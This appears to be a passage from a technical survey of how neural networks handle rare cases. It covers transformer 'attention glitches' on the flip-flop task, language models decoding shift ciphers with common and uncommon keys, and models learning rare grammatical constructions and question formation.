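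Each string in the study has 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. The first instruction is always a write and the last a read. Of the others, 80% are ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. An earlier read also shows the stored bit, so a network only has to remember the bit over the ignores since the last write or read. The chance of at least n ignores in a row before a read is 0.8ⁿ, which is 11% for 10 ignores, 1.2% for 20, about one in 70,000 for 50 and about one in five billion for 100. A standard training run used 160,000 strings with about 4.2 million reads, and only about 50 of those reads came after 50 or more ignores.

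Liu and colleagues made two kinds of rare string common in their tests. In *sparse* strings, 98% of the instructions are ignores, and nearly a third of reads come after a gap of at least 50. In *dense* strings, only 10% are ignores. The gaps are short, but a string contains about 115 writes instead of the usual 26, so a model could confuse many outdated bits with the current one.

### Perfect on ordinary strings

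The main model was a six-layer transformer with 19 million parameters. It made no errors on 26,508 reads in ordinary test strings. On sparse and dense strings, most of its answers were still right, but it made scattered errors that Liu and colleagues call *attention glitches*.

They trained 10,625 transformers, including 500 copies of the main model with different seeds. Error rates on the rare strings varied greatly between seeds, and even within a single run while ordinary accuracy stayed flat. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training data could change these error rates. Network size, which ranged from 46,000 to 101 million parameters, did not predict them either.

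The recurrent network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997, with one layer and 133,000 parameters. It trained on a twentieth as many strings and made no errors on either kind of rare string in any of 100 runs.

A long gap is probably not a rare case for the LSTM, because it gets through 100 ignore instructions by repeating the step "keep the bit" 100 times, and four out of five training instructions require that step. A transformer has to find the write instruction from 100 instructions away, which it has almost never had to do in training.

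### How attention finds the wrong bit

The transformers usually answered correctly after gaps far longer than those common in training. A network that looked only at a short window of recent symbols would do well on ordinary strings but would have to guess after such gaps. A short window also cannot explain the errors on dense strings, where the latest write is more than ten instructions back in only about 0.25% of cases.

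Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can also do the task with two layers of one attention head each. The first layer marks every bit that follows a write. In the second layer, a read gives each earlier position a score equal to its position as a fraction of the string's length, plus one point if it is marked. The bit after the latest write always scores highest, because the position fractions of any two positions differ by less than one point. Attention then turns the scores into weights with an exponential function and takes a weighted average of the contents of all positions. Neighboring positions differ by only 1/512 of a point, so the network must multiply the scores by a factor in the thousands to put nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position.

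A trained network may fall short of this in two ways. One is *dilution*. If all scores lie between −s and s, the largest weight that any one of T positions can receive is

1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−2s)).

With s = 3, this is 89% for 50 positions but only 44% for 512. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes how to counter this drop by scaling the scores up with the logarithm of the length.

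Length alone cannot explain the glitches, because the training and test strings were equally long. The number of writes may matter more. A network can learn to let ignored bits add nothing to the average, so that only the writes affect it. A dense string has more than four times as many writes as an ordinary one, so outdated writes can take up more of the weight in that average.

The other failure is that attention concentrates on the wrong position. Liu and colleagues analyze a one-layer network that encodes each position as a number that increases steadily along the string. The attention score from position i to an earlier position j includes a term κij, where κ depends on the learned weights. If κ is positive and the only write is at the start, positions near the end outscore it in a long enough string, and the network attends to symbols that carry no information. If κ is negative, an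 old write can outscore a recent one. Only κ = 0 works at every length, and training on short strings does little to push κ to exactly zero.

They observed both kinds of error in small networks. They tested one network, trained on strings of 500 symbols, on a string of 834 with two writes near the start. Its attention was correct at first but drifted, and by the end it was almost entirely on recent symbols that carried no information about the stored bit. Another network's attention stayed on the first write even after later ones. But the proof covers a far simpler network than the 19-million-parameter model, so it shows how glitches can arise without establishing that the larger model's glitches arose that way.

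Both failures depend on how the network weighs content against position. If its preference for recent positions is too weak, it cannot separate neighboring writes in a dense string, and if the preference is too strong, nearby ignores outweigh a distant write. Many compromises between the two work on ordinary strings, which would explain why networks with identical scores on those strings fail so differently on rare ones.

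### Rare strings, scale and regularization

Training on an equal mix of ordinary, sparse and dense strings reduced errors far more than anything else Liu and colleagues tried. They detected no errors in 6 of 25 runs. Each rare test set contained about 350,000 reads, so the networks from those runs could still be getting nearly one read in 100,000 wrong.

Using up to ten times more ordinary data or training steps reduced errors on sparse strings, but by much less, and increased errors on dense strings. Several forms of *regularization*, which constrains a network during training, had larger effects. Randomly dropping half of the input representation cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. A penalty on spread-out attention reduced errors about tenfold, though it sometimes produced networks that attended sharply to the wrong write. Fixed position codes helped most on dense strings.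 No combination reliably removed both kinds of error.

### A general rule or wider coverage

The networks trained on rare strings faced test strings of the same three kinds they had trained on, so this was no longer an out-of-distribution test. The test also had no gaps longer than those in training. At 98% ignores, about one string in 170 has only ignores between the first write and the last read, which is the longest gap that fits. A standard training run with one-third sparse strings would include about 300 of these.

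Memorization cannot explain the success, since the test strings were new. But a network could have learned one way of attending for sparse strings and another for dense ones. A string with a dense first half and only ignore instructions in the second would distinguish this from the general rule. The network would have to tell closely spaced writes apart from far away, and all three training distributions are extremely unlikely to produce such strings. Longer strings would be a further test, which the Neural GPU failed when its training included long carries.

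Another test would be to change the input. If a network follows the rule, flipping the stored bit should always flip the answer, wherever that bit appears, and flipping an ignored or overwritten bit should never change it. Liu and colleagues report none of these tests for the networks trained on the mix, so the question remains open. However, 19 of the 25 runs still made errors on kinds of string they had trained on, so most had not learned a fully reliable rule.

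### Attention that measures distance differently

Later designs changed how attention handles position. In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained four-layer transformers on ordinary flip-flop strings. The table shows the percentage of test strings each design got entirely right, averaged over four seeds.

| Position method | Ordinary | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
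| Learned code for each position | 100 | 27.4 | 90.6 |
| Rotary, the usual choice in language models | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |
| Gradual forgetting of older symbols | 100 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Threshold relative attention | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first and third rows show the trade-off clearly. Networks without position codes handled long gaps but could not pick out the last of many writes, while networks with rotary codes could pick out the last write but had trouble with long gaps.

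*Threshold relative attention* discards every position whose content score is too low, then measures distance by counting only the remaining positions. If the network learns to discard everything except writes, the latest write is always one step away, however many ignores follow it. A long gap then looks the same as a short one, so long gaps are no longer a separate rare case and the network needs no training examples of them.

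*PaTH Attention* (2025) makes the relation between two positions depend on the symbols between them, so a later write can change how well an earlier one matches a read. A single layer with this method made errors on 0.0001% of reads in sparse strings, compared with 40.3% for one with rotary codes. The rotary network also failed on 6.9% of ordinary reads, so one layer was not enough for it even without rare cases.

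Results for older methods are less consistent. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed penalty for distance, almost solves both sparse and dense strings. But in the original study, fixed position codes, including ALiBi, had no clear benefit on sparse strings.

### What recurrent networks find hard

A recurrent network can also settle on a heuristic. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (Zhou, 2026) added an instruction that cancels the latest write and restores the bit before it. Undos made up about 5% of instructions. A small two-layer network of the Mamba-2 type, a modern recurrent design, got 98.55% of ordinary strings right. On strings with eleven writes followed by ten undos, which were no longer than the training strings, it got 41.10% right.

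Zhou concludes that to undo a write, the network flips the current bit instead of retrieving the old one. This works after a 1 and then a 0 are written, but it fails after 1 is written twice, because the undo should leave the bit at 1 and the flip changes it to 0. In 38% of the correct answers that Zhou examined, the output was sensitive to bits that an undo had already canceled.

Flipping cannot be the whole explanation. Two random bits are equal half the time, so a network that only flipped would probably make more errors on ordinary strings than this one did. Ten flips would return the last bit written, which would be right half the time if the written bits were random, but the network's accuracy was 41%. The network seems to combine flipping with something else that also fails on repeated undos.

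The larger weakness of recurrent networks is their fixed amount of memory, which easily holds one bit but not a long list. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, showed networks pairs of symbols and then asked for the partner of each. Tiny transformers recalled many pairs, whereas Gated DeltaNet, another modern recurrent design, failed once there were too many. Brösamle's own variant of attention reads only the latest entry that exactly matches the query, which builds the flip-flop rule into the architecture. Networks using this variant also handled long lists, but as language models they only matched ordinary transformers about half their size.

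Hybrid models combine attention and recurrent layers. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter transformer with Gated DeltaNet layers. On a benchmark of long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for the original, but was slightly worse at 4,000. According to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), such models use attention to look up particular items and cannot retrieve them from the recurrent state.

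### Tracking changes in current language models

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to several variables. Giving a variable a new value is a flip-flop write, and harder versions add a number to a variable or swap two of them. Networks with 275 million parameters were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. On plain reassignment, recurrent and hybrid networks remained near-perfect up to 64,000 assignments. Transformers without position codes failed soon after the training length, and those with rotary codes failed at about ten times that length. Swaps were harder for every design. Transformers did not fully learn them even at the training lengths, and the best recurrent networks stayed accurate only up to about ten times those lengths.

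The same benchmark includes Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6. All did well when variables were simply reassigned, so this is no longer an obvious weakness in leading models. But when variables were incremented or swapped, accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

A language model can do well on overwriting without updating a stored state as an LSTM does. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models follow objects that someone puts somewhere, moves or removes. The models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than keeping a running record. They handled a removal by attaching a general tag that suppresses the object, and Tang and colleagues correctly predicted several kinds of mistake from this shortcut.

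Transformers can learn a more systematic method when trained on a single tracking task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. Some learned to combine neighboring swaps into larger and larger blocks, which gives the exact result without processing the swaps one at a time. Others first computed whether the overall rearrangement was odd or even, a shortcut that rules out some of the possible orders, and then combined blocks to choose among the rest.

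## Ciphers with common and uncommon keys

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping around from z to a. The number of places is the *key*, and there are 25 possible keys. If the letters are numbered from 0 for a to 25 for z, the rule for decoding is to subtract the key and add 26 if the result is negative.

With key 13, the word "stay" becomes "fgnl". To decode the first letter, f, we take its number, 5 (counting from a = 0), and subtract 13 to get −8. Adding 26 gives 18, which is s. With key 12, "stay" becomes "efmk", and the only change in decoding is that we subtract 12. The first letter, e, is number 4, and 4 − 12 is also −8, which gives s as before.

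People use some keys more often than others. Key 13 shifts each letter by half the alphabet, so the same shift encodes and decodes, and online forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted keys in a large collection of web text. Key 13 was by far the most common, appearing about 60 times as often as key 2 and over 100 times as often as key 12. Keys 1 and 3 came next, because 1 is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used 3.

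Unlike a long carry, an uncommon key adds no extra steps. It is harder only for a model that has learned the common keys one at a time. For example, such a model can store key 13 as 13 pairs of letters that swap places, but those pairs don't help with key 12. Tables for all 25 keys would have only 650 entries, few enough to count as rule-based by the unit-rule standard of Hu and colleagues. But for most keys, web text contains few examples to learn those entries from.

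### GPT-4 in 2023

McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 ordinary news sentences with each key and asked GPT-4 to decode them. The prompt named the key and included one solved example, and GPT-4 answered without writing out any steps. It got 82% of sentences right with key 1, 76% with key 3, 51% with key 13, and less than 3% with every other key. The older GPT-3.5 got 21% right with key 13 and 0% with every other key.

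The failure with key 2 is the most informative, because a model that counted backward through the alphabet could hardly succeed with keys 1 and 3 but get only 2% right with key 2. It is less clear why GPT-4 did worse with key 13 than with keys 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training data contained a different mix of keys from the web text in which they counted them.

A sentence counted as correct only if every letter was right, which can make a small difference in accuracy per letter look large. If errors were independent, a model with 98.6% accuracy per letter would get about half of all 50-letter sentences right, and one with 92.5% would get only 2%. But GPT-4's answers with uncommon keys were often far from correct. With key 10, they were on average 68 single-character edits from the right answer, compared with 3.4 for key 13.

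McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern when they paired other common tasks with rare versions that are about as hard. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | key 13: 51% | key 2: 2% |
| Form an acronym | from first letters: 76% | from second letters: 3% |
| Apply a linear function | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
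| Sort words | alphabetically: 80% | in reverse: 32% |

The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorting numbers is a useful control because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on one order and 80% on the other, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself.

### Likely and unlikely answers

GPT-4 was also less accurate when the hidden message was an unlikely sentence. McCoy and colleagues made unlikely sentences by replacing words in the news sentences with odd ones and shuffling the result, producing strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With key 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the original sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was not.

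This should not happen to a model that follows the rule exactly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, explain it with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the encoded text is proportional to

P(encoded text | answer) × P(answer).

For an exact decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the second factor has no effect. A model that has learned a key imperfectly gives several answers some chance of being right, and the second factor then favors the most ordinary text among them.

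The errors fit this explanation. With key 13, GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a sentence about names, and "their owl" as "their own" in one about a bridge. On sentences written to contain one such unlikely word, it produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. With key 10, it could extract little from the encoded text and sometimes produced famous quotations instead, including the beginning of Hamlet's soliloquy.

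A test that uses only ordinary sentences will overstate how well a model can decode, because the model can guess part of the answer. Unlikely sentences better test whether the model has learned the rule.

The 2024 study also tested Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Only Claude did well with some of the rare keys, though it was still unusually accurate with a key of 13. McCoy and colleagues take its success with rare keys as a sign of a more general decoding method. This raises the question of how to recognize a general method in a model that also has a skill specific to one key.

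### One peak and two slopes

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, set out to separate the two. They had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words with all 25 keys, this time writing out the decoded letters one by one before giving the whole word. Each way of decoding predicts a different curve when accuracy is plotted against the key:

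- An exact rule gives 100% with every key.
- A skill learned for one key gives a peak at that key. The place to look is 13, because keys 1 and 3 are not only common but also need very few steps.
- Counting through the alphabet with occasional mistakes gives a smooth decline as the number of steps grows. Key 25 needs only one step, since moving a letter 25 places back is the same as moving it one place forward. In general, key k needs k or 26 − k steps, whichever is smaller.
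- A preference for likely answers gives a gap between common words and nonsense words at every key.

Suppose each step goes wrong 1% of the time and any mistake spoils the word. A seven-letter word takes 7 steps with key 1 or 25, for an accuracy of 93%. With key 12 it takes 84 steps, and accuracy falls to 43%. Key 13 takes the most steps and should have the lowest accuracy, at 40%.

GPT-4's results combined the last three patterns. Accuracy fell from key 1 to key 12 and recovered toward key 25, but it jumped at 13, where a model that only counted would be least accurate. GPT-4 was much more accurate on common words than on nonsense words. In a statistical model of the results, the frequency of the key, the number of steps and the probability of the answer each had a clear effect. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

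With keys 4 and 13, both skills are visible in the same answers. The table compares how often all the letters GPT-4 wrote out were correct with how often its final answer was correct. The figures are calculated from Prabhakar and colleagues' counts, with 100 words in each group.

| | Key 4 | Key 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Common words, written letters correct | 26% | 16% |
| Common words, final answer correct | 53% | 70% |
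| Nonsense words, written letters correct | 21% | 16% |
| Nonsense words, final answer correct | 8% | 26% |

Key 13 had an advantage only in the final answers. The letters GPT-4 wrote were correct slightly less often with key 13 than with key 4, as one would expect if 13 takes more counting, although that difference could be chance. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that with key 13 GPT-4 could reach the answer in two ways, through the letters it had written and directly from the encoded word, and that the second could correct mistakes in the first.

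The nonsense words provide the best evidence for a direct route. When the answer is a common word, a model can correct a wrong letter by guessing the word, but guessing does not help with an answer like "xcbrouw". With key 13, GPT-4 still got 19 nonsense words right after writing at least one wrong letter, compared with only one with key 4. Such corrections were not typical of the other keys, where the final answer was generally less accurate than the written letters.

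Some of GPT-4's errors are also good evidence for a general method. With keys from 20 to 23, it often moved letters the right number of places in the wrong direction, decoding key 20, for instance, as if it were key 6. A method that chooses the shorter direction and sometimes mixes up the two directions would produce this mistake, but a stored table for a single key would not.

GPT-4 could also do the necessary arithmetic. When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, its accuracy was almost perfect with every key. But with letters, it could use the general method only by writing out the steps, much as some models need written steps to add reliably. Without written steps, its accuracy was zero with most keys. It did about as badly when told to work through the letters silently and write an asterisk for each.

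The special-purpose heuristic here serves the most common case, while a general but unreliable method covers the rare ones. With cascading carries, one would instead expect a general method for ordinary sums and a patch for the rare ones. The cipher result is closer to the direct shortcuts that Minniti and colleagues' networks seemed to learn for very frequent functions.

### Reasoning models and uncommon keys

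The models that followed were trained to write long chains of thought, which should favor the general method. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's o1-preview decoded ordinary sentences about equally well with keys 12 and 13, but used far more tokens with key 12. On less likely sentences, it was more accurate with key 13. Its accuracy still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely.

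o1-preview's results on other tasks were similarly mixed. It formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy and from first letters with 100%, but again used many more tokens on the rare version. It sorted easy lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. When every word began with i, so that it had to compare later letters, it did substantially better in alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues point out that near-perfect scores on an easy test can hide a remaining difference between the common and rare versions of a task.

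*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) later tested models on 25 words with each of the 25 keys, using only the most likely words from Prabhakar and colleagues' set. All the models were asked to reason step by step. A model that could decode only keys 1, 3 and 13 would score 12%.

| Model | Accuracy over all keys |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 80% |
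| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 94% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98% |

At high effort, o3-mini made 10 errors on 625 words. Even if all of them fell on the 22 uncommon keys, its accuracy there would be 98.2%. So by early 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini, the gap between common and uncommon keys had almost closed for likely words. Newer models probably do at least as well. But Chen and colleagues did not test nonsense words, which GPT-4 had the most trouble with, so their results don't show whether the effect of output probability has also disappeared.

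Better instructions also helped some of the weaker models. Chen and colleagues had each model devise strategies for three sample questions and combine them into general instructions. With these instructions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 44% to 61% and GPT-4o from 80% to 85%. Among the largest models, the gains were greater for uncommon keys, possibly because the instructions explained how to continue past the end of the alphabet. These models could already carry out more of the general method than they did when simply asked to reason. GPT-4o mini, however, fell from 77% to 67%.

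The gap remains with less familiar ciphers. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on nine encryption methods, some custom-made, and reported striking limitations. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2026) asked models to reason in encoded text, which is harder than decoding it. Even leading models struggled to do this in lesser-known ciphers, and further training on examples helped only slowly.

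None of these newer studies compares keys when models answer without writing out steps, so it is harder to tell how far direct computation has improved. The closest evidence is *Base64Bench*, a 2025 test of a common encoding that turns every three characters into four symbols. Without reasoning or tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded or decoded 76% of strings perfectly, and GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting did so for 66%. Common words were easy for all but the smallest models.

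Claude also decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters without a single error. If errors are independent, that requires 99.6% accuracy per character. Claude cannot have memorized such strings whole, but it may have memorized many of the roughly 240,000 possible three-character blocks of letters and digits. The result shows that a model can learn to decode arbitrary content in a common encoding without writing out the steps, but it doesn't show that the model could do the same with a rare encoding.

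Written reasoning is not always counting either. In April 2026, Sweigart gave several chatbots a message encoded with key 13 (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). DeepSeek's published reasoning calculates the first letter from its position in the alphabet, then lists the other letters without any arithmetic. The model could be using a stored table for key 13 or doing the remaining arithmetic without writing it out, and only a test with an uncommon key could distinguish the two.

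Running code avoids the problem. A program treats the key as a variable, so it decodes messages as reliably with key 12 as with key 13, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how likely the message is. McCoy and colleagues found informally that a version of GPT-4 did much better on their 2024 tasks when it ran code.

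## Rare grammatical constructions

In the cipher experiments, GPT-4's skill with common keys helped little with rare ones. Language is better suited to such transfer because a rare phrase often shares most of its grammar with common ones. English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", which is unusual because "a" goes with a plural noun and the adjective comes before the number. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether language models could learn to accept such phrases without seeing any examples of them.

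### A construction missing from the training text

Misra and Mahowald trained small transformers from scratch on 100 million words, about as much language as a person might encounter in childhood. The construction occurred in 2,448 of the 11.5 million sentences, or 0.02%. They trained some models on the full text. For others, they removed the sentences containing the construction and repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same.

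The test used 2,027 new examples of phrases like "a beautiful five days", all rated by people as clearly acceptable. A model passed if it scored an example above all four faulty versions of it, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The score was the phrase's probability, adjusted for its length and for how common its words are. Models trained on the full text passed 70% of the time, and models trained without the construction passed 47%.

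Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. A fairer baseline is 20%, because the right phrase would rank first one time in five if all five phrases were scored at random. The 47% result is still far above that. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words got 0%.

Misra and Mahowald also replaced every example of the construction in the training text with a scrambled version, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text passed tests of the scrambled order 37% of the time. Models therefore judged the real construction better with no examples than an invented one with over 2,000, which makes the transfer clearer. Missed examples probably don't explain the difference, because adding 300 scrambled phrases to the text hardly changed the results.

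The models also learned some of the construction's limits. People reject "a blue five pencils" because "blue" describes each pencil individually, and models that had never seen the construction also gave low scores to phrases with adjectives of this kind.

### Which relatives helped

To find the source of this knowledge, Misra and Mahowald removed both the construction and more common patterns, then measured how much the scores of correct examples fell.

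| Removed pattern | Example | Sentences removed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word order after "the" and similar words | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" with a plural | a few plums | 55,373 | large |
| The previous pattern, plus measurements treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | large |
| Adjectives being commoner than numbers after "a" or "an" | a beautiful day | 571,874 | large |

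Removing the same amount of unrelated text did less harm than any of the three removals with large effects. The first pattern looks most like the construction, but removing it had little effect, probably because "the" goes with plural nouns anyway. Phrases like "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time" treat several units as a single quantity, which is the unusual step in the construction. Removing such phrases made unseen examples 36.5% less likely on average.

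The last, cruder pattern is that adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. This favors "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days" regardless of meaning. Some of the models' success therefore came from a word-order shortcut and some from a more abstract similarity. Misra and Mahowald report how each removal changed the scores, but not how it changed the 47% accuracy, so it is unclear how much the shortcut and the similarity each contributed.

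Removing the related constructions did much less damage when the 2,448 examples stayed in the training text. Misra and Mahowald also split the examples into two halves of 1,224, one with many different adjectives, numbers and nouns and the other with frequent repeats. Models trained on the varied half gave new examples higher scores. Varying only the adjectives or only the nouns also helped, but varying only the numbers did not.

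### Two rules for forming a question

The missing construction had relatives that pointed to the right answer. When a statement becomes a question, the common cases are compatible with a wrong rule as well. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?", and two rules give this result:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb, such as "can", "will" or "does", to the front.
- The structural rule moves the auxiliary of the main verb to the front.

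The structural and linear rules for forming questions give different results when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, as in "My walrus that will eat can giggle." The structural rule moves the main auxiliary and correctly gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" In most sentences, the first auxiliary is also the main one, so a learner rarely sees evidence against the linear rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could learn the structural rule only if they were born with a bias toward it.

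*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) tested this with recurrent networks, which have no such built-in bias. The networks learned to copy statements and to turn them into questions. Statements with a clause in the subject appeared only in the copying task, so every question in training fitted both rules. McCoy and colleagues then had the networks turn statements of this type into questions and checked which auxiliary came first.

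They trained six network designs on two versions of the language, with 100 sets of starting weights for each combination, making 1,200 networks in total. Five of the six designs got over 94% of ordinary test sentences exactly right. On the withheld questions, only one design, a gated recurrent network with attention, moved the main auxiliary much more often than the first. Most LSTMs with attention moved the first auxiliary, but one moved the main auxiliary almost every time. Even the best design produced the whole question correctly in only about 13% of cases, so moving the main auxiliary does not show that a network can form the question.

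All six designs chose the main auxiliary more often when the auxiliaries had to agree with their subjects, as in "the walrus does" and "the walruses do". Agreement in common sentences gives a network additional training in matching verbs to their subjects.

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), the same researchers added a second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present. Only networks that received each sentence's correct grammatical tree followed the structural rule in both tasks. Networks of one design without such trees began between 17% and 90% of questions with the main auxiliary, depending on the random seed.

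### Sentences that teach the structural rule

McCoy and colleagues included the copying task to familiarize the networks with clauses inside subjects. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the sentences in this task can determine which rule a transformer learns for questions.

In one experiment, the questions stayed the same and only the sentences to copy changed. None of the 50 random seeds led to the structural rule when there was no copying or when the copied sentences had clauses only at the end. When every copied sentence had a clause inside its subject, which linguists call *center embedding*, the networks strongly favored that rule. All the networks scored 100% on ordinary questions.

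A sentence such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table" shows why center embedding helps. The verb "are" agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet", so to predict it, a network has to connect it to a subject on the other side of a clause. Once a network can do that, it has most of what it needs to find the main auxiliary in a question. When the clause comes at the end of the sentence, nearby words are usually enough to predict each verb.

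Mixing the two kinds of sentence made the outcome unpredictable. When clause-final sentences made up only 1% of the copied ones, networks were much less likely to learn the structural rule. At 10%, the runs that stabilized ended with accuracy near either 100% or 0% on the withheld questions, depending on the seed. Others kept swinging between high and low accuracy as training went on. Both rules answer every training question correctly, so those questions don't favor either one. As with the flip-flop networks, these differences did not show up in ordinary accuracy.

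A few complex sentences could even strengthen the wrong rule. When 1% of the copied sentences were center-embedded and the rest were clause-final, networks consistently learned the linear rule and scored 0%. Accuracy rose to about 25% when Qin and colleagues removed the center-embedded sentences, but only because the networks then followed neither rule.

The variety of sentence structures mattered too. Qin and colleagues varied the number of different grammatical trees among 50,000 center-embedded sentences. With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable, but networks learned no general rule. In a run with a single tree, the network used the structural rule on questions with that tree or a similar one and performed at chance on very different ones, as a patch would be expected to. Between 5 and 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, networks reliably learned the structural rule.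 The general solution appeared once there was too much to memorize, as it does in grokking above a critical dataset size, but here the number of structures mattered rather than the number of examples.

These networks had a vocabulary of only 72 words. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested transformers trained on more natural text, such as transcribed speech and simple stories. They scored the models on how often they preferred the correct question to the one the linear rule produces, so chance was 50%. After training on 10 to 50 million words with all the deciding examples removed, the models scored 54% to 56%. Putting those examples back at their natural frequency, about 0.2% of sentences, did not help, and models trained on 100 million words scored 52%.

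Models trained on the same amounts of Wikipedia text, which has denser syntax, scored 59% to 61%. This small advantage fits the finding that complex sentences favor the structural rule, although Yang and colleagues describe the child-oriented text as the better training material for questions. GPT-2 (2019), which trained on far more text, scored 79%, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all three question types. Leading models therefore handle this rare case well, but one cannot tell from such scores how much of this ability comes from common sentences and how much from the many direct examples in their training data.

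### Invented adjectives

A model can also generalize to new cases without using a rule. English turns adjectives into nouns with the endings *-ity* and *-ness*, as in "availability" and "selfishness". To turn an invented adjective into a noun, a model could apply a rule based on the adjective's ending or use the same noun ending as similar words it has seen. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) investigated which of these GPT-J does. They chose this open language model because its training text is public.

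Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, so a rule and a comparison with similar words predict the same noun. Hofmann and colleagues therefore focused on adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*, which take either ending. They fitted two simple computer models to the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training text. One derives rules and applies the most reliable one that fits. The other stores all the words and chooses the ending with the greatest total similarity to the new word. On invented adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*, the two models agreed only 54% of the time.

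For "pepulative", one of these adjectives, the rule model predicted *-ity*, because that ending is more common after *-tive*. But the word resembles "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, while "manipulativity" occurs 26 times. A version of the analogy model that counts every occurrence of a word predicted *-ness*, and so did GPT-J.

Across all the invented adjectives ending in *-ous*, this version of the analogy model matched GPT-J's choices 70% of the time, compared with 66% for the best rule model. For those ending in *-ive*, the figures were 69% and 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

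Hofmann and colleagues also looked for analogy in the regular cases. They reasoned that if GPT-J formed "selfishness" by rule, its preference for that word over "selfishity" should not depend on how often "selfishness" occurs in the training text. They compared nouns that occur at most ten times with those that occur more than a hundred times. In all ten classes of adjective, GPT-J was more confident about the frequent nouns, though the effect was smaller in the more regular classes. They conclude that GPT-J uses no rule even in the more regular classes, and that analogy produces regular behavior when all the similar words take the same suffix.

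That conclusion goes further than the evidence. GPT-J's training data included all the nouns in this comparison, so the model could have stored the frequent ones and still have a rule for new words. The experiment does rule out a model that forms every regular noun by rule and stores none of them.

GPT-J's choices also differed from people's. For invented adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*, the version of the analogy model that best matched the judgments of 22 English speakers counts each known word once, however often it occurs. GPT-J gives more weight to words that occur often. A single frequent word can therefore influence a model's treatment of a rare one more than several less frequent words that favor the opposite choice. GPT-4 agreed with the speakers on only 44% of the *-ive* adjectives and 40% of the *-ous* ones.

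### Form and meaning

Language models can more easily accept a rare construction as grammatical than understand it. The phrase "let alone" occurs about four times per million tokens in the training text of Olmo 3, an open language model. In "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", it implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reported that models trained on a human-scale amount of text learned the form of this construction but not its meaning.

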